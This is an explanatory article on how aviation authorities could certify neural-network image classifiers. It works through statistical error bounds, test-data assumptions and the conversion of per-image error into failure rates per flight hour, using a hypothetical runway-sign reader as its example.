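# Certifying machine-learning classifiers in aircraft systems when individual models have no performance lower bound

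## How aircraft systems are certified, and where a learned classifier does not fit

In aircraft certification, a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), decides whether an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, and must supply more of it when a failure could do more harm. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might take a camera image and return the name of the sign in view. The best image classifiers are machine-learning models, usually neural networks, which engineers build by fitting a very large number of numerical parameters to labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. Aircraft makers want to use these models because nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a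 sign, a runway or another aircraft in a picture. But certification practice developed around equipment that breaks and software that people write line by line, and a learned classifier does not behave quite like either.

### Severity sets the target

Safety engineers reason about failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that one or more failures or errors contribute to. For example, the loss of all airspeed indication during an approach is a failure condition that could result from several different failures, such as broken sensors. Section 25.1309 of the US standards for large aeroplanes, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended, ties the permitted probability of each failure condition to its severity. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines five severity classes and a maximum probability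 for each. The last column of the table gives the design assurance level (DAL) that normally goes with each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
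| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probabilities are averages over a whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the failure condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 60 million hours in all. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a major failure condition would occur about 600 times in that fleet, and at 10⁻⁷ a hazardous one would occur about six times. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophes from any one cause is 0.06, so a given cause will probably never produce one.

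The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft in service have remained acceptably safe under it.

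The FAA requires more than a calculated probability below the ceiling. It treats the numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment, and it also requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure cause a catastrophic failure condition, however improbable that failure is. A "single failure" includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of one another. Three redundant channels that could all go wrong from one cause therefore count as one channel for this purpose.

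### Levels of assurance for things without a failure rate

Engineers can measure the rate at which a pump wears out, but there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for a software error, according to the tool supplier Rapita Systems. The error is in every copy from the first day and appears only when the software receives a particular input. Engineers can test every state of a simple device but not of a complex one, so for complex devices the FAA accepts development assurance instead. This is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous that work must be, from E (lowest) to A (highest).

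Three industry documents organise most of this, and *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the output of one feeds the next. ARP4761 covers safety assessment. Engineers work out what would follow if each aircraft function failed or misbehaved, class the result by severity, and then use fault trees and similar methods to check the design against the target. ARP4754 covers development of the whole system. Engineers turn aircraft functions into system requirements, choose an architecture with its redundancy and monitors, and assign a DAL to each part. DO-178C covers the software and lists objectives for requirements, design, code and testing, more of which apply at higher DALs.

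None of the three is law. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lets an applicant propose another means of compliance (a method the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a requirement). The alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety. An applicant with a new method for machine learning therefore has to show this equivalence or wait for new rules.

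### One requirement, from sentence to coverage report

A small invented example shows what DO-178C achieves for ordinary software. Suppose the system requirement reads: "While taxi mode is on, the system shall sound a caution if ground speed exceeds 30 knots." The software team refines this into more detailed requirements, which state how often the program reads the speed and what it does if the speed signal is missing. A programmer then writes a decision with two conditions, "taxi mode is on" and "speed is above 30", and records which requirement the line implements. A reviewer can trace the system requirement to that line of code and back.

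The tests come from the requirement, not the code. The caution must sound at 31 knots in taxi mode. It must stay silent at 30 knots in taxi mode and at 31 knots with taxi mode off. Another test inputs a missing or implausible speed. Anyone can work out the correct result of each test from the requirement before running the program.

Then the team measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised. For level A software, DO-178C calls for modified condition/decision coverage, in which every decision takes each possible outcome, every condition takes each possible value, and each condition changes the outcome on its own. The first three tests above achieve this. The first and second differ only in speed, the first and third only in taxi mode, and the outcome changes both times. Level B requires only that every decision take each outcome and every statement run, and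 level C only that every statement run. If a line never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains unneeded code. Requirement-based tests show that the program does what it should, and coverage gives evidence that it contains little code beyond what that requires.

All of this depends on having a requirement precise enough to refine, which Goodloe calls an actionable specification in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. He formulates it as a condition ψ on the starting state and a condition φ on the result. A program is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. Anyone who can write φ can also work out what counts as undesired behaviour.

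### Three networks and a runway sign

The running example is a hypothetical system, and all its numbers are illustrative. A camera in the nose of an aircraft films the taxiway ahead. Three neural networks each assign every image one of 20 labels, such as "no entry", "holding position for runway 27" or "no sign". The networks form an ensemble, which is a group of models that perform the same task and whose outputs the system combines. This system uses a majority vote. It adopts a label if at least two networks return it, and reports no reading if all three differ.

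The engineers who build it start with a large set of correctly labelled images. They use most of these as training data, to set each network's parameters, and hold back the rest as test data, to count its errors. Each network labels 99 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly and gets about 100 wrong. The engineers also write down an operating domain, the conditions in which the airline may use the system: daylight, visibility above 1,000 metres, 30 named airports and one model of camera. They then freeze the parameters, which do not change in service.

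The training data are pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) of an image and its correct label. A network is a function h_θ with parameters θ, and training searches for values of θ that make h_θ(xᵢ) agree with uᵢ as often as possible. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group of aviation, rail and car engineers, distinguishes three errors in this procedure. Approximation error occurs if the family of functions that the network can represent does not contain the true relation between images and labels. Estimation error occurs because the training data are only a sample of the images that the camera will capture. Optimisation error occurs if the search stops at parameters that are not the best available.

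A team that followed its plan perfectly would still have all three, so they are not mistakes. This is already a problem for development assurance, whose purpose is to find and correct mistakes.

### Where the trace stops

A requirement cannot be followed through this system as it could with the speed caution. "The system shall read runway signs correctly" is easy to write, but it cannot be refined into conditions on the input and output, because the input is a grid of pixel values and nobody can state in terms of pixels what makes a sign a "no entry" sign. Goodloe gives the example of a team that has gigabytes of bird pictures but no way to specify what a hummingbird is. In practice, labelled examples stand in for the specification. They fix the right answer for the images in the set but not for any others, including nearly all those the camera will see in service.

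The link from requirements to code is also missing. In classical software, a reviewer can point to the line that compares speed with 30. In the network, no single parameter implements "no entry", and nobody can pick out in advance a group of parameters that does. Training set all the parameters together in response to all the images, so a reviewer cannot tell which requirement they serve by reading them one by one. Delseny and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that classical software gets its behaviour from instructions, while a learned component gets it from data.

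Code coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it is little evidence that the network classifies correctly. The program that runs a trained network consists mainly of loops that multiply, add and replace negative values with zero, so a handful of images, perhaps a single one, will execute every line and take every branch. If the trained parameters were replaced with random numbers, the coverage report would look the same, although accuracy would drop to that of guessing. Full coverage was informative for the speed caution because its logic was in the branches rather than in trained parameters. Researchers have proposed measures suited to networks. The most common counts the neurons that the tests activate, but Goodloe considers it easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

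Some properties of a network can be specified exactly. The best known is local robustness, which means that for a given image x₀ and a small distance δ, every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ receives the same label as x₀. Tools can sometimes prove this, at least for small networks. But certification of a sign reader depends on whether its labels are correct, which local robustness does not establish. A network that reads "no entry" as "taxiway B" for every slight variation of the image also satisfies the property.

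The difficulty is specific to perception, where the examples are the only specification. Perception is also where aircraft makers have the strongest reason to use machine learning. Goodloe gives ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, as an example of a use that avoids the difficulty. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write down what a learned version must do and test it against that.

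### From advising the pilot to steering the aircraft

How much this matters depends on what the aircraft does with the label, even if the networks are identical. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) considers three uses of one sign-reading network, and its assignments carry over to the three-network example. If the system only reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can also see it, a wrong reading has a minor effect and DAL D is enough. If it watches for "no entry" signs and brakes the aircraft when the pilot does not react, the paper assigns DAL C. If it feeds the steering of an aircraft that taxis itself, a wrong reading could put the aircraft on an active runway, and the level rises to B or A. On the usual scale, the maximum allowed failure probability per flight hour drops from about 10⁻³ for DAL D to 10⁻⁷ for B or 10⁻⁹ for A.

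Where a failure falls in that range depends mostly on the pilot. The FAA allows a lower severity class when the crew can recognise the failure condition and act on it, but the applicant must verify that the crew will notice, and crew action can't replace sound design. There is some reason to doubt that a crew will notice a classifier's errors, because a wrong label sounds exactly like a right one, whereas a failed display goes dark or shows a flag. The pilot can catch a wrong label only by looking at the sign, and may look less often after hearing a thousand correct readings. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew errors, so the minor classification depends on judgment about how people will use the device.

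Severity also depends on which wrong label the classifier gives. A test score such as 99 per cent does not show this, because it counts every wrong label as one error. Luettig and colleagues rate the errors of a learned classifier that identifies, from current and voltage, what kind of lamp or other device is plugged into an aircraft computer. In their ratings, confusing two lamp colours has no safety effect, calling a healthy lamp broken is minor, and calling a broken lamp healthy is major. Treating some other device as a lamp is catastrophic, because it could start a fire. Similarly, mistaking one taxiway letter for another usually leads to a wrong turn, while missing a holding position can cause a collision.

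The gaps in the trace begin at DAL C. From that level up, DO-178C requires structural coverage and verification of detailed software requirements, which are among the objectives that Dmitriev and colleagues find problematic for a network. DAL D requires neither, and they conclude that a learned component can meet the objectives that remain. The established process therefore accommodates the sign reader while it only advises, but not once the system can act on its own.

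For the version that steers, the safety assessment needs either a figure for how often the vote will yield a dangerous label or a substitute that the authority accepts. The three networks provide neither. Each has a test score, but none has a performance lower bound, which is a justified statement that its accuracy is at least a given value under stated conditions and at a stated confidence. All three are therefore unbounded members of the ensemble. For handwritten software, the accepted substitute is the DO-178C process at the required DAL. Its detailed requirements and coverage steps give the authority reason to accept it in place of a number, but those steps do not provide the same assurance for a learned classifier.

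## What a performance lower bound is, and when a classifier has one

Suppose the engineers claim that one of the sign-reading networks is wrong on at most 2 per cent of images. A performance lower bound also specifies which images the claim covers and how sure the engineers are of it, because the claim means little without those details.

Let D be a probability distribution over pairs (x, u) of an image and its correct label. D describes what the camera will capture in service, and how often. The error of a frozen network h is the probability that h mislabels an image drawn at random from D:

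err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ u]

The network has a performance lower bound if someone can justify the statement that, with confidence 1 − δ, err(h) ≤ ε. Its accuracy is then at least 1 − ε, so a lower bound on performance is an upper bound on error. The formulas are usually shorter when written for error.

The confidence level describes the procedure that produces ε. The true error is fixed but unknown, and the engineers calculate ε from randomly drawn test images. The procedure has 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) if at most 5 per cent of the test sets they might have drawn would give an ε below the true error. This happens when a test set contains too few difficult images.

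An operating domain alone does not determine D. For example, "Daylight, visibility above 1,000 metres" does not specify how often the sun will be low and in the camera's field of view, and the error depends on that. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) therefore ask the applicant to list the operating conditions and their expected proportions.

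### Test scores, single images and robustness proofs

A performance lower bound has to allow for luck in the test sample, so a test score alone is not a bound. Each sign-reading network got about 100 of 10,000 test images wrong, or 1 per cent, but a network with a true error rate of 1.15 per cent would do that well or better on about one such test set in twelve.

A bound also does not guarantee that any particular image will be labelled correctly. A frozen network gives the same image the same label every time, so it is either always right or always wrong on that image. A network that always misreads one worn holding-position sign at one airport can still have an error below 1 per cent, if fewer than 1 per cent of all images in service show that sign. But an aircraft based at that airport may pass the sign before every take-off.

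Formal verification does cover single images, and every image in a small region around them, usually by proving local robustness. One technique, abstract interpretation, calculates with ranges instead of single values. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), and within the region a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for "no entry" is above the highest possible score for every other label, then every image in the region gets the label "no entry". The ranges are wider than necessary because the tool doesn't track some of the relations between neurons, so it can fail to prove a true property. Other tools turn the whole network into a set of constraints and use a solver to search for a counterexample. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace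 studied such methods in a joint project, ForMuLA.

Such a proof holds without any δ, but it covers very little of D. If the region allows each pixel to change by 2 grey levels out of 255, a cloud that darkens the picture by 10 levels moves it outside the region. Even if the engineers proved robustness around all 10,000 test images, the next image from the camera would almost certainly lie outside all of the regions. Durand and colleagues rejected formal verifiers for their system because the verifiers are slow and work only on small networks of a simple type. For systems with few inputs, however, such as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, tools can sometimes verify a property over the whole input space.

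### No bound yet, or no useful bound at all

The three sign-reading networks may be very accurate even though nobody has established a bound for them. Every frozen network has some true error on a given D, and 100 per cent is always a valid upper bound on that error. The safety assessment needs a much smaller ε, which the engineers might be unable to justify for various reasons.

A classifier may lack a useful bound because its makers have too little evidence. If they have only 500 test images, even a perfect score would show only that the error is below about 0.6 per cent, although the true error might be 0.001 per cent. More testing would solve that problem, but not that of a network whose true error is 0.8 per cent when its task allows 0.1 per cent. A valid procedure would hardly ever return an error bound ε of 0.1 per cent for that network, so the engineers would need a better network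 or a narrower operating domain. If conditions in service keep changing, there may also be no fixed distribution D for a bound to refer to.

The evidence so far suggests that a shortage of test images is often not the main problem. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on MLEAP, a research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the agency. It cites a railway example and an automotive example in which learned components performed far below what the safety objectives required.

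### Bounds from held-out test images

The most direct way to obtain a bound is to test the frozen network on images that played no part in its development. If the engineers draw n such images independently from D, the number of errors k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The exact method chooses ε as the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have had a probability of only δ:

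Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

For 100 errors in 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives ε = 1.18 per cent.

When the network makes no errors, the sum has only one term and the equation becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is ε ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If a network labels 3,000 independent images without a mistake, its error rate is below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

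Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound with simpler arithmetic. The probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives the margin to add to the test score:

t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, t is about 1.2 percentage points, whatever the number of errors. The table compares the two methods at 95 per cent confidence.

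| Errors | Images | Exact bound on error | Hoeffding bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.60% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.69% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.18% | 2.2% |

Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for a network that is wrong half the time, when chance affects the score most, so it is wider than necessary for very accurate networks. To show an error rate below 0.01 per cent, the exact method needs 30,000 images without a mistake, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 million. But Hoeffding's inequality also works for scores other than right and wrong. For example, the engineers could give a missed holding position a penalty of 1 and a confused taxiway letter a penalty of 0.1, and bound the average penalty.

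Both methods treat the network as a black box, so they apply equally well to networks of any depth. Establishing an error bound near 1 per cent takes little testing, but establishing a very small one takes a lot, even before converting errors per image into failures per flight hour.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

Most images in a random test are easy cases. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous-flight company Xwing, propose a framework in which an algorithm chooses the test cases instead. Their example is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. In their safety assessment, they classify failure to detect the runway as a major failure condition and set its permitted probability at 10⁻⁴ per approach.

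They describe an approach by a few parameters and give each a probability distribution, and these distributions take the place of D. To make plotting easy, the worked example uses only two parameters, a glide slope angle centred on 3 degrees and a distance to the runway of up to 4 nautical miles. An algorithm called Bayesian safety validation picks settings of these parameters, runs the detector on simulated images for them, and records whether it fails. It fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model of where failures lie, to the results and uses it to choose further settings that help locate the boundary between success and failure. It then estimates the failure probability by weighting the failure region by how often real approaches would enter it.

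After 33 iterations the estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the permitted value. Durand and colleagues had deliberately stopped the algorithm early to show what an applicant could do about a bad result. One option was to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the requirement.

This is a useful way to find where a network fails, but the paper gives no confidence interval for the estimate, so 5.8 × 10⁻³ is not a performance bound. An estimate below 10⁻⁴ would not be a bound either without a confidence interval. Supporting 10⁻⁴ at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. A few dozen iterations can replace them only if the surrogate predicts correctly for settings the algorithm never tried and the simulated images cause the same errors as real ones. Durand and colleagues recommend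 flight tests to check both. Flight tests at a few well-chosen points can expose a bad simulator, but showing that a simulator has no rare faults would take many more.

### Bounds from the training data

The engineers could use far more images if they did not have to hold any back. But they can't put the training error into the formulas above, because the network's parameters were chosen to fit the training images. Generalisation bounds correct for this by putting an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on D.

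The simplest version assumes that training selects one network from M candidates. For a single candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap larger than t to exp(−2nt²). The chance that at least one of the M candidates has such a gap is then at most M times as large. Setting M·exp(−2nt²) equal to δ gives a margin that holds for all the candidates at once, including whichever one training selects:

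t = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ combinations of values, so ln M is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the margin is about 1,050 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so this bound is true but useless. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

VC theory, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, replaces the number of candidates with a measure of their flexibility. The VC dimension of a family of two-label classifiers is the largest number of images to which the family can assign labels in every possible way. If a family can match any labels on the training images, even random ones, a perfect training score is no evidence that the network has learned to read signs. The VC dimension of a neural network is at most roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers.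 For a network with a million parameters and 20 layers, that is about 20 million, far more than the number of training images. A refinement, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random labels on the available data. EASA's report explains that this still does not give a useful bound for deep networks, which often have more parameters than training images and can fit random labels perfectly.

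PAC-Bayes bounds ("probably approximately correct", combined with Bayesian ideas) charge only for what the network has learned. Before looking at the data, the engineers choose a prior P, a probability distribution over parameter values. Training then yields a second distribution Q, concentrated on parameters that fit the images well. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of networks drawn from Q exceeds their average training error by no more than

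√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q away from P. A huge network can have a small margin if training moved it only a little. With a divergence of 5,000 and 100,000 training images, the margin is about 16 percentage points. A margin of one point would require a divergence of about 11, but training a network to tell 20 signs apart will normally move it much further than that. The formula applies to networks drawn at random from Q, but the aircraft would carry one network with fixed parameters, so the engineers would need a further argument to cover it.

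Deep networks often do well on new images even when the theoretical bound on their error is above 100 per cent, and researchers can observe this on held-out data. The bounds have to hold for every network in the family, or for everything at a given distance from the prior, and training usually finds a network much better than the worst of these.

European aviation researchers have studied whether such bounds could be used in certification. In a 2020 joint report on neural networks, EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autonomous flight software, classified the bounds by whether they take the data and the training algorithm into account. The MLEAP project adopted this classification and computed selected bounds for a small test problem and then for aviation uses, including a speech recogniser for air traffic control, a system that finds damage on aircraft in photographs, and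 networks for ACAS Xu. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the project's summary, that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. A sign reader that works from camera images would most likely be a deep network, so the bounds would probably be inconclusive for it too.

A bound that is far too high could still help engineers choose between two designs, if the design with the lower bound generally had the smaller gap. The full MLEAP report cites a 2020 experiment that compared more than 40 measures of network complexity on over 10,000 trained image networks. Some measures surprisingly failed to predict the gap, and some of those based on parameter size tended to be lower for networks with larger gaps. MLEAP recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis. For a deep network that reads signs,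 the bound itself will have to come from held-out images.

### Testing the assumptions on the sign reader

Each sign-reading network should have an error below 1.18 per cent according to the exact formula. The networks are still unbounded members because nobody has yet justified the formula's assumptions for them.

The first problem is that video frames are not independent. An aircraft that taxis past a sign may film it in 100 almost identical frames, and a network that reads one of them correctly will probably read them all correctly. If the network reads 3,000 images without an error, but they come from only 30 such passes, then in the worst case the engineers have 30 independent trials, and the bound on the error rate is 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. They can avoid overstating the evidence by counting passes instead of frames, although passes on the same afternoon at the same airport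 still share light and weather.

The same question arises for the test set of Durand and colleagues, which contains 3,488 images from nine flights. No landing sequence contributed images to both the training and test sets, but errors on images from the same flight may still be correlated. A perfect score would give a bound of 0.09 per cent if all 3,488 images were independent, but 28 per cent if only the nine flights were. Without knowing how strongly errors within a flight are correlated, one can't say where between these values the bound lies.

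Test images can also depend on the training images. The MLEAP report mentions teams that duplicate or alter images before splitting the data. If the engineers made five brighter and darker copies of every sign image and then split the collection at random, nearly every test image would have a near-copy in the training set. The network would score well on these test images because it had trained on nearly identical ones.

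The labels also need checking, because the formulas count disagreements between the network and the label, and the label may be wrong. The true error can be as high as the rate of disagreement plus the rate of wrong labels. If an annotator reads a dirty "27" as "21" and the network does the same, the mistake counts as a success. Durand and colleagues send their images to outside annotators and check a random sample of each batch. If the engineers inspect 1,000 labels and find no mistakes, then by the rule of three up to 0.3 per cent of the labels could still be wrong, so they could not use the set to show an error of 0.01 per cent.

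The test images must also come from the same distribution as the images in service. If the engineers collected theirs at all 30 airports but only in summer, they would have few pictures of signs in low winter sun and none of signs with snow on them, though both conditions can occur within the operating domain. Let D be the distribution of test images, and let τ be the total variation distance between D and the service distribution (the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions). The error in service can then be as high as ε + τ. With τ = 5 per cent, a bound of 1.18 per cent becomes 6.18 per cent.

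Nobody knows how to measure τ accurately for camera images. Galibert and colleagues point out that judging objectively whether a data set is representative requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the scenes the camera could capture. They tried a range of tools and found none that measures representativeness directly. Restricting the operating domain makes the problem easier. Durand and colleagues train on the airports where their aircraft will operate, and call this "healthy" overfitting. The sign reader's makers can do the same with their 30 airports, because the bound need not cover any others. They still have to match the proportions of weather, light and traffic in their data to those in operation, and that match can deteriorate after approval.

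The network on the aircraft must be the one that the engineers tested. Engineers often have to convert a network to run on an aircraft computer, for example by storing each parameter with fewer bits, and the converted network is a different function that can give different labels. The second EASA-Daedalean report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), treats it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after conversion. The simplest solution is to calculate the final test results on the converted network, as Durand and colleagues do.

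Repeated use of the test set also weakens the bound. If engineers build 1,000 versions of a network and keep the one with the best test score, part of its advantage will be luck. If the list of versions is fixed in advance, the formula with ln M applies, and the Hoeffding margin on 10,000 images rises from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. In practice, developers look at the errors, change the network and test again, so the list is not fixed in advance. Cima and colleagues allow several models to be evaluated on one test set, but warn that doing so without careful control can invalidate the guarantees.

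Durand and colleagues have a separate certification team keep the test images away from the developers. When a network falls short, the team may describe its failures in general terms but not hand over the failing images for training. This prevents the most serious misuse, training on the test images, but the descriptions still pass some information from the test set into the next version. After several rounds, a cautious authority could ask for a fresh set of flights before it accepts the final figure.

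Even when all these assumptions hold, a network can meet a bound on its average error and still perform badly on one group of images. Suppose the airline asks to extend the operating domain to night, and 200 of the 10,000 test images show signs in the dark. The network misreads 60 of these and 40 of the 9,800 daylight images. The total is again 100 errors, or 1 per cent, but the error is 30 per cent at night and 0.4 per cent by day. From the overall bound, the engineers could conclude only that the error at night is at most 59 per cent, which is 1.18 per cent divided by the 2 per cent share of night images. Galibert and colleagues raise the same issue when they ask how the errors of a model with 95 per cent accuracy are distributed.

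The remedy is to bound each group separately, which requires far more testing. With 30 airports and 20 labels, there are 600 combinations. To show an error below 0.1 per cent in every combination, with 95 per cent confidence that all 600 bounds hold at once, the engineers would need about 9,400 independent images of each, all classified correctly, or 5.6 million in total. They would also have to choose the groups beforehand, and the average would still hide a weakness that nobody had thought of, such as signs seen through a wet lens.

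## From error per image to failures per flight hour

Suppose the engineers settle all of these questions and show, at 95 per cent confidence, that one sign-reading network mislabels at most 0.1 per cent of the images it will receive in service. The safety assessment still can't use that figure directly, because its limits are on how often an effect on the aircraft, such as taxiing onto an active runway, occurs per flight hour. Converting errors per image into failures per flight hour requires facts about the aircraft and the airport as well as the network.

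### From a wrong label to a failure condition

Only some wrong labels can cause harm, and the engineers need the error rate for those. As with the night images, this rate can be much higher than the overall one. If 2 per cent of images show a "no entry" sign, a classifier can miss the sign in 5 per cent of those images and still have an overall error of 0.1 per cent.

The rate also depends on exposure, or how often the aircraft relies on the function. On a four-hour flight, the sign reader works only during taxiing, and the aircraft may approach two "no entry" signs. If the system missed one such sign in 1,000, it would miss an average of 5 × 10⁻⁴ signs per flight hour.

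An error also has to last long enough to cause a failure. If the system acts only when several readings agree, one misclassified image among many correctly classified ones has no effect. A second sensor or the pilot may catch some of the remaining errors, but neither lowers the failure rate much if it tends to fail when the network does.

Engineers combine these quantities in a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes below. They add the probabilities when any one of several rare causes is enough to produce the failure, and multiply them when two things must both fail and the two are independent. If the network and the pilot each miss one sign in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same sign once in a million approaches. If glare on the sign affects both, they could both miss it as often as once in 1,000 approaches.

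Fault trees normally leave out software errors, which have no agreed failure rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that they can include a learned component. Images on which a frozen network fails arrive with a long-run frequency equal to the network's error on the distribution D. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects aviation authorities to require numerical targets for learned components in addition to a DAL.

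### One hour of images

The sign reader's camera delivers one image per second, or 3,600 in an hour of taxiing. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the classifier mislabels about 3.6 of them. If a single mislabelled image could cause harm, 97 per cent of such hours would contain at least one such error. The calculation changes if only five mislabelled images in a row cause harm.

If errors are independent, any given five images are all wrong with probability (10⁻³)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵. A run of five could begin at 3,596 places in the hour, so the expected number of runs is about 4 × 10⁻¹² per hour. That is well below even the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

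But the network may misread particular signs for as long as they are in view. If all signs stay in view equally long, an error rate of 0.1 per cent of images means that the network misreads the sign in 0.1 per cent of encounters. The dangerous run then occurs once in 1,000 encounters, or once in 100 hours of taxiing at ten signs an hour.

The network is 99.9 per cent accurate in both cases. The table shows the cases in between, assuming the chance of an error depends only on whether the network misclassified the previous image.

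| Chance that a wrong image follows a wrong image | Runs of five or more per hour |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 0.1 |

The calculated failure rate therefore depends far more on whether errors are independent than on how accurate the network is. Cutting the network's error rate per image by a factor of ten would cut the failure rate by a factor of 100,000 if errors are independent, but only by ten if they persist for a whole encounter. Persistent errors seem much more realistic for a camera, because successive frames are nearly identical and a run of errors ends only when the picture changes enough.

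In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) gives conversion formulas for failures caused by one error, by a run of consecutive errors, or by a certain number of errors within a time window. The formula for runs counts only separate blocks of five, so it gives 7 × 10⁻¹³ for the sign example. All three formulas assume independent errors, which Dalla Corte calls a strong assumption. Dalla Corte presents the conversion as a possible direction for later work, outside the certification process that the thesis proposes, and also questions whether targets written for random hardware failures suit learned components at all.

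### An emergency-braking system

Pai works in the opposite direction, from the safety target down to the network. Pai's example is an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a neural network to look for "no entry" signs. The system can warn the crew or brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning. The pilot is still the main protection, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

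The design comes from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. Pai corrects one point in its fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can also be missing when all the equipment works, if the network does not recognise the sign.

The fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An average flight meets two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, this happens with probability

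Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

The formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement for p slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses one image in ten appears good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

Pai also calculates how much test data the engineers need. Pai allows the measured error to differ from the true error by 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test set of 26,393 independent images, which is a practical size, keeps the chance of a larger difference to 0.1 per cent.

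The weak point is again the assumption that errors are independent from one image to the next. The system must detect a sign within 85 metres. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. If every miss persisted through those 1.2 seconds, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Even if the 12 images behaved like three independent groups of four, it would miss 2.8 per cent of signs, or 140 times the target.

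Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, which violates the binomial model's assumption of independence, but argues that the model serves only to set requirements. To verify those requirements, engineers must use realistic, correlated image sequences and may not rely on the binomial formula.

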